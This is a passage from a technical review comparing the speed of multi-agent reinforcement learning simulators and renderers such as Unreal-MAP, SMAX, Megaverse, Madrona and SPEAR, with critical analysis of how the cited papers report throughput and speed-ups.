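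At a dilation factor of 32, total throughput was about 400 steps per second with 8 processes and over 1,000 with 128, so 16 times as many processes gave about 2.5 times the throughput. Each step covers half a simulated second, which takes at least 15.6 milliseconds at this factor. With 8 processes, each one took about 20 milliseconds per step, close to that minimum. With 128 processes, each one took roughly 128 milliseconds per step, probably because they spent most of their time waiting for a processor core or for the learning program.

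The group also says that at the lower setting the server could finish 50 such runs at once, each of 100,000 episodes, within three hours. That would require battles to last about 45 steps on average, less than half of the 100-step limit. Fifty runs at 400 steps per second would also total 20,000 steps per second, but in the group's later measurements, a run at 1,040 steps per second used 8.9% of the processor, which suggests a maximum nearer 12,000.

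### Unreal-MAP against four other simulators

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Hu and colleagues compare Unreal-MAP with four other simulators, using tasks with about 20 agents where possible. One of the four is JaxMARL, a set of common MARL environments that Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote in JAX, a Python library whose programs can run on graphics processors. This lets the simulation and the training share one card.

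| Simulator | Steps per second | Frames per second | Processor use | Memory | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal-MAP | 1,040 | 1,340,000 | 8.9% | 13.6 GB | 2.7 GB |
| SMAC | 1,210 | 9,670 | 4.6% | 33.5 GB | 2.9 GB |
| MPE | 1,620 | 1,620 | 9.5% | 3.9 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Unity ML-Agents | 10,200 | 10,200 | 25.6% | 10.2 GB | 5.6 GB |
| JaxMARL | 200,000 to 2.7 million | 200,000 to 2.7 million | none given | 132 GB | under 24 GB |

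Hu and colleagues almost certainly copied the JaxMARL row rather than measuring it. Rutherford and colleagues report 190,000 steps per second for a StarCraft-like battle of 27 units against 30, and 2.7 million for one of 5 against 5. Rounded, these are the two ends of the table's range. Neither battle has about 20 agents. Both figures come from 10,000 parallel copies with random actions and no neural network, on an Nvidia A100 card.

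The memory entry also gives a computer's capacity, not JaxMARL's measured use. The 132 GB is the memory installed in a machine that Rutherford and colleagues used for a separate training test, and the "under 24 GB" matches the capacity of that machine's RTX 4090 card. The row therefore combines speeds from one computer with the specifications of another. It makes JaxMARL appear to need four times as much memory as SMAC, but there is no evidence that it does.

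Among the other rows, Unreal-MAP is 14% slower than SMAC and 36% slower than MPE, which supports the group's claim that its speed is comparable to that of common environments. SMAC needs the most memory of the four because every copy runs the full StarCraft II game. ML-Agents is about ten times faster than Unreal-MAP but uses three times as much of the processor, so it completes 3.4 times as many steps for the same processor time.

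That result fits poorly with the group's own case against ML-Agents. Hu and colleagues argue that it has problems with training efficiency, citing Kaup and colleagues. Kaup and colleagues relied on publications, documentation and earlier reviews, and did not time the engines themselves. They argue that Unity's developers optimised it for games, where a steady frame rate matters more than maximising the number of steps, and that this is most harmful when many bodies interact. They also note that Unity uses longer frames under load, which could give an experiment high throughput but a coarser simulation at each step.

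The table doesn't list how many parallel copies produced each figure, or what the ML-Agents task was. A task with a few simple bodies would run much faster than a battle with missiles, so the tenfold gap is weak evidence of a difference in speed between the engines.

### Why the highest frame rate means little

JaxMARL runs its StarCraft-like battles at a higher frame rate than Unreal-MAP, although Hu and colleagues claim that Unreal-MAP's 1.34 million frames per second is the highest of the simulators they compare. Even in their own table, the upper end of JaxMARL's range is twice as high. The JaxMARL entry is also too low. One step in its battles contains eight game ticks, as in SMAC, but the table multiplies SMAC's steps by eight to get frames and leaves JaxMARL's unchanged. With the same correction, JaxMARL reaches 1.5 million frames per second in its slower battle and 22 million in its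 faster one.

The frame rate depends on how finely a researcher divides time. Unreal-MAP's figure is 1,040 steps multiplied by 1,280 frames. Halving the frame length would have doubled the frame rate, if the engine had kept up, but the agents would have learned from the same number of decisions.

Simulated seconds per real second is a fairer measure of simulator speed. Unreal-MAP simulates half a second per step, so 1,040 steps make 520 simulated seconds. StarCraft II runs at 16 ticks per second at its "Normal" speed and 22.4 at "Faster", the usual speed for competitive play, so SMAC's 9,670 ticks make about 430 to 600 simulated seconds. By this measure the two simulators are about equal, although Unreal-MAP has a 139-fold lead in frames in the table.

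The table lists equal numbers of frames and steps for ML-Agents, which implies one frame per decision. At Unity's default physics interval of 0.02 seconds, 10,200 steps would cover only about 200 simulated seconds, less than half of Unreal-MAP's figure. These short steps are necessary if agents need to choose 50 times per second, as they might to keep a body balanced, but most of them add little if agents only choose which enemy to attack.

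There is also some reason to doubt that Unreal-MAP computes 1,280 frames per step. In the test with 8 processes, each process would have had to compute 64,000 frames per second, which leaves under 16 microseconds for a frame with 20 vehicles. A game running at 60 frames per second has about a thousand times as long for each frame, though it also has to draw the picture. Perhaps 2,560 is the number of frames per real second instead. The group's training runs used a dilation factor of 64, and 2,560 divided by 64 gives 40 frames per simulated second, an ordinary rate. Each step would then have 20 frames, and the throughput would be about 21,000 frames per second. This is a guess, and Hu and colleagues give 1,280 in both versions of their paper.

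### Grid and particle worlds on a graphics processor

Rutherford and colleagues compared the speed of their JAX environments with the originals on a machine with an A100 card and a 64-core AMD processor. They ran each environment for 1,000 consecutive steps with random actions. The figures below are steps per second. In Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. In the Ant task, four agents each control two joints of one simulated robot.

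| Environment | Original, 1 copy | JAX, 1 copy | JAX, 100 copies | JAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE Spread (particles) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 520,000 | 40 million |
| Coin Game (grid) | 20,000 | 4,700 | 410,000 | 40 million |
| Overcooked (grid) | 1,900 | 3,600 | 300,000 | 17 million |
| Ant (physics) | 1,800 | 270 | 18,000 | 760,000 |

With a single copy of the environment, the JAX version is slower than the original in three of the four environments, and 15 times slower in MPE. Starting a task on a graphics processor takes a roughly fixed time, and one small world doesn't involve enough computation to offset it. The JAX version's advantage comes from running thousands of worlds with the same instruction.

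The comparison is somewhat unfair to the originals, because each ran as a single copy on a 64-core processor. If 64 copies had run in parallel without slowing each other down, the advantage of JAX at 10,000 copies would fall from about 480 times to 7.5 in MPE and from about 8,900 times to 140 in Overcooked. Parallel copies don't scale perfectly in practice, so the true gaps are somewhere between these figures. They are still large for grid worlds, but for MPE the popular description of "thousands of times faster" depends on leaving most of the processor idle.

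A throughput figure also means little without its set-up. Rutherford and colleagues measured 83,000 steps per second for the original MPE with three agents, while Hu and colleagues measured 1,620 with about 20 agents. The larger task has some 60 times as many pairs of discs that might collide (190 against 3). For SMAC, Hu and colleagues measured the higher speed, 1,210 steps per second, presumably with many copies. Rutherford and colleagues measured 83 and 27 steps per second for single copies of two battles.

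### Ten million steps

One Unreal-MAP training run of 100,000 episodes needs up to 10 million steps. At the reported speeds, simulating that many steps would take:

| Simulator | Steps per second | Time for 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal-MAP, about 20 agents | 1,040 | 2.7 hours |
| MPE, about 20 agents | 1,620 | 1.7 hours |
| Overcooked, original, 1 copy | 1,900 | 1.5 hours |
| Overcooked, JAX, 1 copy | 3,600 | 46 minutes |
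| Unity ML-Agents, about 20 agents | 10,200 | 16 minutes |
| Overcooked, JAX, 100 copies | 300,000 | 33 seconds |
| Overcooked, JAX, 10,000 copies | 17 million | 0.6 seconds |

The original Overcooked is a small grid with two cooks, yet one copy of it takes more than half as long to run as a battle between 20 vehicles in Unreal. It was slow because it ran as ordinary Python code, one copy at a time. Much of the speed that people now associate with grid worlds comes from rewriting them for graphics processors, which is easier when the rules are simple. Unreal-MAP can't be sped up this way because its physics runs on the main processor.

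### Why training gets less of the speed-up

Rutherford and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps on the JAX version of Overcooked in about one minute, or about 83,000 steps per second. At that rate, 10 million steps would take about two minutes, roughly 200 times as long as the 0.6 seconds in the table.

Random actions are one reason for the gap, because they need no policy network, and a speed test doesn't update any networks either. If simulation takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole run becomes faster by

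$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

By Amdahl's law, if simulation takes 90% of the run time ($f = 0.9$) and becomes 1,000 times faster ($s = 1{,}000$), the whole run is about 10 times faster, and an infinitely fast simulator would barely improve on that.

The other reason is that learning algorithms can't make good use of so many copies. The Overcooked agents trained on 64 copies instead of 10,000. The algorithm collected 256 steps from each copy before every round of updates, so 10 million steps would allow about 610 rounds. With 10,000 copies, the same number of steps would allow only four, and the agents would spend almost the whole run acting on policies that had barely changed. This problem is worse for value-based methods such as QMIX. Rutherford and colleagues had to use fewer copies for these methods, which took ten minutes to train on Overcooked, while policy gradient methods took one.

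In their tests, a single training run was up to 14 times faster on MPE and up to 31 times faster on the StarCraft-like battles than with existing software. They also advertise a speed-up of 12,500 times, which applies when thousands of runs share one card. In the QMIX test on MPE, one run took 130 seconds and 1,024 simultaneous runs took 198 seconds, because a single run leaves most of the card idle. One run took an hour and ten minutes with the older software.

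So someone who needs a single trained team gets a speedup of 10 to 30 times, which is useful but won't change what they can attempt. Someone who needs many seeds or settings gains far more. Experiments like Hu and colleagues' algorithm comparison, with its 525 or more runs, benefit most, provided the runs fit into the card's memory together.

JAX needs arrays of fixed size, so the number of agents can't change during an episode. In battles, a destroyed unit stays in the simulation and submits dummy actions until the episode ends. Rutherford and colleagues list environments with a variable number of agents or very large observations among the cases their approach doesn't handle well.

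### Physics on a graphics processor

Detailed physics can run on a graphics processor too. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) has five tasks in which a robot arm helps a simulated person, for example by scratching an itch, brushing teeth or washing an arm. Both the robot and the person are learning agents. The robot controls seven joints, and the person controls two or three, enough to turn the head towards a spoon or lift an arm. The agents receive numbers such as joint angles, contact forces and distances. The physics runs in MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo.

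The group estimates that a training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes with 1,024 copies of the simulation on one graphics card, based on timing five rounds of updates and scaling up to the full 610. The equivalent run in Assistive Gym, an older simulator for similar tasks that runs on the main processor, took about 8.3 hours. The group describes this 25-fold difference as a rough indication rather than a controlled comparison, because the runs also used different training software.

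The difference was much larger in simulation alone, where Assistax was 139 to 412 times as fast as Assistive Gym. Assistax reached 32,000 to 40,000 steps per second on an A100, and Assistive Gym reached 97 to 228. But Assistive Gym ran as a single copy in this test, as the originals did in Rutherford and colleagues' tests. During the 8.3-hour training run, it used several processes and reached about 1,300 steps per second. Running Assistive Gym in parallel therefore explains most of the difference between 412 and 25.

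Simulation takes up most of the training time in Assistax, unlike in Overcooked, where a faster simulator would hardly shorten training. At the measured speeds, simulating 40 million steps takes 17 to 21 minutes, and the full training runs for the same tasks take 19 to 24 minutes. Faster physics would therefore shorten an Assistax run.

Hinckeldey and colleagues say that their Assistax tasks run at the speed of grid worlds. This is true of the original Overcooked, which is about 20 times slower than Assistax as a single copy, but not of the JAX version, which is more than seven times faster than Assistax with a tenth of the copies. In training, the JAX version is only two to three times faster, at 83,000 steps per second against 27,000 to 37,000, because the simulator no longer limits its speed. The claim is therefore roughly right for training time.

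Assistax is about 30 times faster than Unreal-MAP, but it simulates two bodies at close range, while Unreal-MAP simulates 20 vehicles on a battlefield. MJX becomes much slower as the number of collisions grows, so Assistax simplifies contact by replacing detailed shapes with capsules and boxes and turning off collisions between parts that are unlikely to touch. It has no cloth or soft bodies, so the sponge in the washing task is rigid.

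## Speed tests with camera images

The speeds so far are for agents that receive numbers rather than camera images, which are much larger. A missile car in Metal Clash receives 340 numbers per observation, or about 1.4 kilobytes at four bytes each, while a 640 × 480 colour image takes up about 920 kilobytes. The engine has to draw each image and send it to the learning program, and with some tools the sending takes far longer than the drawing.

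### One picture from engine to learner

After computing the physics for a step, the engine works out which objects the agent's camera can see and sends the graphics card a list of commands to draw them. The card draws the picture into an off-screen buffer, an area of its own memory that no monitor displays. Once the card has finished drawing, the engine can copy the picture to the computer's main memory.

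The learning program is a separate Python process, so the engine also has to pass it the picture. The engine can send the picture through a socket, a channel for messages between programs, or put it in memory that both programs can access, which saves a copy. Python usually shrinks the picture to the size the policy network expects, such as 84 × 84, and copies it from main memory back to a graphics card, where the network runs.

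### Every agent adds a view

Agents in the same world share its physics, but each needs its own camera image. For each image, the engine has to find the visible objects, draw them and read back the result. With $n$ agents, this adds roughly $n(c_{draw} + c_{move})$ to the step-time formula for agents without cameras.

Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in UnrealZoo by comparing the older UnrealCV interface with UnrealCV+, their improved version, on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card. Each agent received 640 × 480 pixel images, and the results are averages over six scenes.

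| Agents | Steps per second, UnrealCV | Steps per second, UnrealCV+ | Pictures per second, UnrealCV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 54 | 108 |
| 6 | 13 | 25 | 150 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 160 |

With five times as many agents, the newer interface delivers only about 50% more pictures per second, so the step rate falls almost in proportion to the number of agents. A step takes about 7.5 milliseconds plus 5.5 milliseconds per agent, which closely fits all three measurements. If this pattern held for larger numbers of agents, one copy of the simulator could never deliver more than about 180 pictures per second. With the older interface, each agent adds about 12 milliseconds to a step.

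The saving of 6.5 milliseconds per agent comes partly from sending fewer messages, since Python now sends the commands for all agents in one batch and gets one batch of results back. It also comes partly from changes the group made to how the engine draws masks and depth images.

The scene affects speed about as much as the interface does. With 10 agents, UnrealCV+ runs at 31 steps per second in a small garden and at 10 in the medieval countryside, the largest scene, with over 8,500 objects. The six per-scene results average 20 steps per second, not 16, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

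At 16 steps per second, one copy of UnrealZoo takes a little over seven days to run 10 million steps, and almost twelve in the countryside scene. Unreal-MAP needs 2.7 hours for the same number when its vehicles receive numbers instead of images, although it probably reached that speed with many copies running at once. Running more copies of UnrealZoo would probably help less because they would have to share the graphics card. The test also left out the policy networks.

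### Drawing pictures and moving them

UnrealZoo's figures don't separate the time spent drawing an image from the time spent transferring it. Roberts, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two more directly in their paper on *SPEAR*, a Python library that can control any Unreal application. They built two Unreal projects that were identical except that one used the SPEAR plugin and the other used UnrealCV+, then timed both on the same view of the same scene at 1920 × 1080 pixels on an RTX 4090.

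| Set-up | Milliseconds per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal alone | 7.7 | 130 |
| Unreal alone, with the extra work for a second, off-screen view | 17.7 | 56 |
| UnrealCV+ | 286.9 | 3.5 |
| SPEAR, basic version | 40.5 | 25 |
| SPEAR with shared memory and asynchronous commands | 17.8 | 56 |
| SPEAR, the same with two frames of delay | 13.6 | 73 |

The second row is the best estimate of drawing time, because it includes the off-screen view that a learner would receive but no transfer to Python. UnrealCV+ takes 269 milliseconds longer, so it spends about 94% of its time transferring the image and waiting. That share is 56% in the basic version of SPEAR. With both improvements, SPEAR takes only 0.1 milliseconds longer than Unreal does without Python, so the share is almost zero.

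Shared memory lets the engine write each image directly into an array that Python can read. Asynchronous commands let Python queue requests without stopping the engine to wait for each answer. On its own, shared memory cuts the basic version's time to 31.6 milliseconds, and asynchronous commands cut it to 37.3. Together they save almost twice as much time as the sum of their separate savings.

Most of the time spent transferring images can be avoided, unlike the time spent rendering them. The second view added 10 milliseconds to each frame. If every further agent's view added as much at this image size, rendering alone would take about 100 milliseconds for 10 agents. That would limit the simulator to fewer than 10 steps per second, even if transferring the images took no time.

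The 94% figure is probably too high for typical training because it comes from 1920 × 1080 pictures. These have 6.75 times as many pixels as the pictures in Zhong and colleagues' test and almost 300 times as many as an 84 × 84 picture, so there is much more data to move. Picture size explains only part of the UnrealCV+ result. Zhong and colleagues measured 83 colour pictures per second with it at 640 × 480, or 12 milliseconds each. Scaling that time by pixel count gives about 81 milliseconds at 1920 × 1080, not the measured 287. The scenes and computers differed, and Roberts and colleagues were testing a rival to their own tool, so the exact ratio needs an independent check.

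They also compared SPEAR with two older Unreal simulators, AirSim (for drones and cars) and CARLA (for driving). They could not load the same scene in all three, so they adjusted SPEAR's scene until each simulator ran at about 90 frames per second without Python. AirSim then delivered 2.6 frames per second to Python, and SPEAR delivered 32.3. With two frames of delay for both simulators, CARLA delivered 32.7 and SPEAR delivered 37.1. SPEAR is therefore much faster than tools with slow communication, but only slightly faster than CARLA, which was already efficient.

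### Acting on old pictures

The delay increases speed because the engine no longer waits for the graphics card. It returns an image that it began two frames earlier and starts on the next frame while the card is still drawing. For SPEAR, this raises throughput by about 31%, from 56 to 73 frames per second, with no drawback for someone collecting images for a dataset.

Delayed camera images change the task for agents that have to react to one another. Suppose each environment step contains one frame, and two agents are carrying a television towards a sofa. Without delay, the second carrier sees the first one's turn at the next step and responds, and the first sees that response one step later, so the exchange takes two steps. With a delay of $d$ frames it takes $2(1 + d)$ steps, or six steps for a two-frame delay. An agent can remember its own recent actions and allow for them, but it can't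 know what its partner has done since the image was rendered, so even a camera that shows the whole room gives only partial information.

How much a delayed image matters depends on the number of frames per decision. With 15 frames per decision, Unreal-MAP's default, an image two frames old is only slightly out of date.

None of these speed tests trained agents with delayed images, but Zhong and colleagues tested something similar. They varied how often an agent could act as it tried to follow a moving person through a plain room. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes at 30 decisions per second, 62% at 10 and 34% at 3. A low decision rate differs from a delay, but in both cases the agent acts on old information. The experiment also had only one learning agent. With several, each would react late to others who were also reacting late.

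### Drawing many small views at once

Game engines are designed to draw one large picture at a time. Stanford's lecture slides *Simulating Virtual Worlds to Train Agents* (2023) give the usual target as 4K pictures at 30 to 60 frames per second with advanced lighting. A 4K frame has as many pixels as 2,025 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. Drawing one picture of that size gives a modern graphics card too little to do, while the main processor still has to prepare the drawing commands. OpenAI met this problem when it built a renderer for robot training on top of Unity. *ORRB* (2019) explains that games need every frame quickly, but training needs as many frames as possible in total, and at small sizes the bottleneck is the set-up work on the main processor rather than the drawing.

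In *Large Batch Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shacklett, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by drawing up to 1,024 views in one request. The graphics card treats them as tiles of one large frame, which spreads the set-up work over the whole batch. Detailed scenes can take up gigabytes of memory, so up to 32 copies of the simulation share each scene, and the program keeps loading new scenes in the background. Idle processors on the card also discard objects outside each camera's view before the card draws them.

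The group trained agents to navigate 3D scans of real buildings using 64 × 64 pixel images. On one RTX 3090 card, training ran at 13,300 colour images or 19,900 depth images per second, compared with 140 and 180 for the previous best system. Only part of this gain comes from batching, because the group also used a smaller network and smaller images. With the old network and image size, the batch system reached 2,000 colour images per second, about 14 times the old speed.

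The faster agents performed somewhat worse. On test buildings, agents with colour images reached the goal in 95.7% of episodes, down from 97.7%, and their score for taking short routes fell from 92.0 to 83.7. Agents with depth images lost about three points on the same score. Each building had only one agent, the physics was very simple, and the lighting was fixed in the scans.

Each agent still adds a view when rendering is batched, so a batch of 1,024 tiles covers about 100 worlds with 10 agents each, instead of about 1,000 worlds with one agent each. But batching makes each view much faster to render, and agents in the same world can share one copy of its geometry.

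### Megaverse

Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021), in *Megaverse*, applied the method to worlds with several agents. In their eight tasks, agents with their own 128 × 72 colour cameras explore mazes, build towers or cross obstacle courses. On one RTX 3090, Megaverse produced 327,000 pictures per second, compared with 6,100 from DeepMind Lab on the same computer. On eight older cards it reached 1.15 million. Each agent's picture is counted separately, so with four agents per world, 327,000 pictures per second is about 82,000 environment steps per second.

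The group used a slower card to test what each of its two main optimisations contributed. One was batched drawing, and the other was merging neighbouring blocks of the landscape into larger ones to leave fewer shapes to process.

| Optimisation | Pictures per second |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20,700 |
| Merged blocks only | 29,600 |
| Batched drawing only | 45,700 |
| Both | 210,000 |

Merging blocks and batching together make the simulator ten times faster, though either alone gives at most slightly more than a twofold gain. Without merged blocks, physics on the CPU limits the speed. Without batching, communication with the graphics card does.

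Megaverse gives up much realism to run this fast. Its worlds consist of plain blocks in random single colours. Agents move freely but can put objects down only at fixed points on a three-dimensional grid, which avoids most of the physics of contact and stacking. In this respect, Megaverse partly resembles a grid world, although its agents still have to learn from images.

### Keeping everything on the graphics card

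Megaverse still runs its physics on the CPU and, by default, copies the images to main memory. In newer simulators, the world's state can stay on the graphics card. *High-Throughput Batch Rendering for Embodied AI* (Rosenzweig, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a renderer for Madrona, an engine that simulates thousands of worlds on one graphics card. The simulation writes every object's position to a table in the card's memory, and the renderer reads it from there.

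At 128 × 128 pixels, the renderer exceeds 100,000 frames per second in simple scenes, and it reached 25,000 on an Nvidia H100 in detailed apartments averaging 7.4 million triangles each. On the H100, ray tracing, which follows lines of sight from the camera into the scene, was faster than the usual method of drawing triangle by triangle, because cards for AI work have less of the hardware that draws triangles. The images have simple lighting. The project's notes on version 0.2 of Madrona list only colour and depth as outputs, with optional shadows, and users who want other outputs have to change the renderer's code.

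These frame rates are far higher than Unreal's, but the pictures are much smaller. SPEAR's 73 frames per second at 1920 × 1080 amount to about 150 million pixels per second. Madrona's 25,000 apartment pictures per second amount to about 410 million, less than three times as many, on a more expensive card. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from dividing the card's work into thousands of small pictures, which is what a learner needs.

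Driving researchers have since built simpler and faster renderers for large groups of agents. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used Madrona to build Gigapixel, which draws cars and pedestrians as boxes and lane markings as thin strips. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics card, where an agent step is one decision by one agent. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, report 500,000 agent steps per second on one H100. Each agent step includes several camera views, so the renderer draws 2 million pictures per second.

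Pictura renders its pictures on the same general-purpose processors that run the policy network, so the pictures never leave the card. It has no textures or lighting. Vehicles are boxes with a different colour on each side, so agents can tell which way they face, and traffic lights are coloured discs. But agents can't see through walls or other vehicles, as agents with numerical observations often can. The group trained its driving policy for 50 billion agent steps, which would take about 28 hours at Pictura's top speed. At UnrealZoo's 160 pictures per second, rendering that many pictures would take almost ten years.

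*PyBatchRender* (2026) describes a batched renderer, built on the open-source game engine Panda3D, that draws up to a million frames per second in simple scenes. The renderer doesn't simulate physics, so researchers have to supply it themselves.

### A first-person view of a tile map

*JAXenstein* (Tao and Konidaris, 2026) uses ray casting, a much older method that the 1992 game *Wolfenstein 3D* made popular. For each column of pixels, the program follows a ray from tile to tile until it hits a wall. The distance to the wall determines how tall and how dark the wall looks in that column. Tao and Konidaris wrote the whole simulator in JAX.

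At 64 × 64 pixels, JAXenstein was about six times as fast as ViZDoom, which runs on the engine of the game *Doom*, and MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator. MiniWorld was tested on an easier map, which if anything favoured it. Both ViZDoom and MiniWorld draw larger images and then shrink them. When Tao and Konidaris left out the shrinking, JAXenstein was only about three times as fast as ViZDoom, so resizing had taken roughly half of ViZDoom's time.

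JAXenstein's maps have to be grids of tiles without stairs or differences in height, and objects are flat images. There are no other characters yet, so it can't be used for MARL. It can turn a grid-world maze into a first-person task with the same layout, which makes it easier to compare the two. Tao and Konidaris have already converted one task from MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds.

### What the faster renderers give up

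| Renderer | Picture size | Reported speed | Hardware | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Batch Simulation | 64 × 64 | 13,300 pictures per second, training included | RTX 3090 | Resolution, changing light |
| Megaverse | 128 × 72 | 327,000 pictures per second | RTX 3090 | Textures, detailed shapes, free placement of objects |
| Madrona, detailed apartments | 128 × 128 | 25,000 pictures per second | H100 | Resolution, realistic light and materials |
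| Gigapixel | Several sizes | 50,000 agent steps per second | A100 | Realistic appearance, detailed shapes |
| Pictura | Several sizes | 2 million pictures per second | H100 | Textures, lighting, detailed shapes |
| JAXenstein | 64 × 64 | About 6 times ViZDoom | One processor core | Height differences, 3D objects, other characters |

All of these simulators give up something that makes a modern engine look realistic. Speed tests don't measure whether agents learn anything useful from that realism.

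### When the network becomes the bottleneck

Once images can be rendered quickly, the policy network takes up most of the time. Megaverse rendered 327,000 images per second, but training on them ran at only 42,700, about 13% of that speed. DeepMind Lab ran at 4,600 in training, so Megaverse's lead over it shrank from 54-fold in simulation to ninefold in training. In Shacklett and colleagues' system, the network accounts for nearly 60% of the time even though it is small. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which uses Madrona to train robots from camera images, also found that updating the policy had replaced rendering as the bottleneck.

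Faster rendering would hardly have helped Rowe and colleagues, who wanted to train a large network of the kind that drives real cars. They found that reinforcement learning from images took too much computation because every step required running that network. Instead, they trained a small policy on numerical observations and then trained the large camera-based network to imitate it, much as Jain and colleagues did for FurnMove in *GridToPix*. Yin and colleagues avoided the problem by using a small image network that they could train directly with reinforcement learning.

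The time saved is still large for small networks. Ten million steps with 10 agents require 100 million pictures. Training on them takes about 40 minutes at Megaverse's speed, while UnrealZoo needs a week just to produce them. But UnrealZoo's pictures have 33 times as many pixels and show far more detailed scenes.

### Learned video models as simulators

A neural network called a world model can also generate the pictures without a game engine. It learns from recorded play to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's controls. *MultiGen* (2026) describes a multiplayer one for *Doom*. Each player has a separate copy of the model, and all copies read and update a shared record of the world, so that the players see each other in consistent places. Adding players doesn't slow the system down, but each one needs an Nvidia A100 card to run at about 20 frames per second. Ten agents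 would get 200 pictures per second from ten A100s, only slightly more than UnrealZoo's 160 from one RTX 4090. The model also learned from over 10 million frames recorded in the real game, all on one map for the multiplayer tests. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for *Counter-Strike 2*, with each player's model on a separate machine. For now, generating pictures for groups of agents is more expensive with learned models than with game engines.

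## The same game rebuilt without its engine

Most speed comparisons between simulators also compare different games. A vehicle battle in Unreal and a maze of plain blocks differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the gap in speed to the engine alone. The closest thing to a controlled test is to take a game that researchers already use, rewrite its rules without the original software, and time both versions. If the copy is faithful, the original software accounts for the difference in speed, and any difference in what agents learn comes from something the copy left out.

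Besides replacing the engine, a rebuild usually changes the programming language, the processor and the number of copies that run at once, and often some of the rules. Like the originals, the rebuilds below give agents numbers instead of camera images, so comparing the two can show how much computation an engine's rules and physics need, but not how much its graphics need.

A speed-up means more when the rebuilt game closely matches the original. The strictest way to check the match is to play the same moves in both versions and compare every state. A looser check is to run the same trained policy in both versions and compare its scores. The weakest is to train the same algorithm separately in each version and compare the learning curves, which can look alike even when the games differ.

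### What SMAX keeps from StarCraft

Rutherford and colleagues replaced StarCraft II with SMAX, a battle simulator written in JAX in which units are discs on a flat plane.

| | SMAC | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| One environment step | Eight game ticks | Eight game ticks |
| Actions | Move in four directions, stop, attack a chosen enemy | The same |
| Sight and attack ranges | Fixed values | Each unit's own StarCraft II values |
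| Zerg health | Regenerates at 0.38 points per second | Does not regenerate |
| Protoss shields | Recharge after 10 seconds out of combat | No shields, but more health |
| Unit types | Include medivacs, colossi and banelings | Leave out these three |
| Order of actions | Random within the game loop | Some actions simultaneous, so battles can end in a draw |
| Scripted opponent | Walks to a fixed point and attacks whatever it meets | Searches for enemies and chases them |
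| Reward | Share for damage grows with the number of agents | Half for damage, half for winning |

Most of the simplifications look harmless. Battles end long before regenerating 0.38 health points per second makes much difference, and units in a small skirmish rarely get the ten seconds without combat that their shields need to recharge. For simplicity, SMAX also leaves out three unit types with special mechanics. Rutherford and colleagues write that SMAX includes all the original SMAC scenarios, but they list only eight, and any scenario with one of those units must be missing. They added three scenarios with random units and starting positions because SMAC's battles vary too little to be a demanding test.

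The change of opponent matters more, because in SMAC the scripted enemy is part of the environment. SMAC's script often fails to chase units that run away. The script in SMACv2, a later version with random starting positions, does chase them, but it has access to every unit's position and can keep switching between two targets at similar distances. An agent can learn to exploit either behavior. The SMAX script uses only what its units can see.

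In SMAX, a team that copies the enemy's script exactly can expect to win half its battles only when the two sides are equal. Rutherford and colleagues argue that copying the script could always achieve this, so any lower win rate is a failure to learn. But in six of the eight scenarios from SMAC the enemy has more units, for example 30 marines against 27, and a team that copied the script there should expect to lose more often than it wins.

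SMAX also lets two learning teams fight each other without the extra engineering that StarCraft II requires. A team can mix units from StarCraft's three races, which the original game does not allow.

### Three speed-ups that are easy to confuse

Rutherford and colleagues timed both simulators with random actions. The 2s3z map has two stalkers and three zealots on each side, and 27m_vs_30m has 27 marines against 30. The figures are environment steps per second.

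| Map | SMAC, 1 copy | SMAX, 1 copy | SMAX, 100 copies | SMAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2.7 million |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

The simulation speed-up is therefore about 32,500 times on the small map and 7,000 times on the large one, but both figures compare one copy of SMAC with 10,000 copies of SMAX. As with MPE and Overcooked, running copies of SMAC on all 64 processor cores could cut the speed-ups to as little as 500 and 110 times.

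Running more copies speeds up the large battle less because it fills the graphics card sooner. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies multiplied throughput by 60 in the small battle but only by 17 in the large one, which has 1,596 pairs of units that might collide or see each other, compared with 45 in the small one.

A single training run speeds up by much less, at most 31 times. The group measured this by training agents with IPPO, a version of MAPPO in which each agent's critic sees only what that agent sees, and comparing the whole process with the older PyMARL software running SMAC. The computer had a 20-core processor and one RTX 4090 card. A policy gradient run of 10 million steps on SMAX took about ten minutes on average. If the 31-fold gain applied to that run, the SMAC equivalent would take about five hours.

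Ten million steps in ten minutes is about 16,700 steps per second, far below 2.7 million, mainly because the group trained on only 64 copies at once. At the single-copy speed of 540 steps per second, 64 copies could produce at most 35,000 on the small map. So the simulator probably takes around half of the training time, even after its speed-up.

The last kind of speed-up counts many training runs that share one card. If one run takes $T_{old}$ with the older software and $K$ simultaneous runs take $T_{new}(K)$ with the new, the speed-up per run is

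$$\frac{K \, T_{old}}{T_{new}(K)}.$$

In the group's QMIX test on MPE, 1,024 simultaneous runs took 198 seconds, while one run in PyMARL took 4,200 seconds. That makes each run about 21,500 times faster on average, but a single run on its own is only 32 times faster.

The claim that SMAX training is 40,000 times faster is of this kind. Rutherford and colleagues state it for a single Nvidia 2080 card, but their paper gives many-run timings only for MPE. If one run is at most 31 times faster, a 40,000-fold speedup needs at least 1,290 simultaneous runs, and more if they slow each other down. This kind of comparison also limits the older software to one run at a time, although a large server can handle dozens, as Hu and colleagues describe for Unreal-MAP. The 40,000 figure is best read as an upper limit for someone with thousands of seeds or settings to test.

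### Whether agents learn the same things in SMAX

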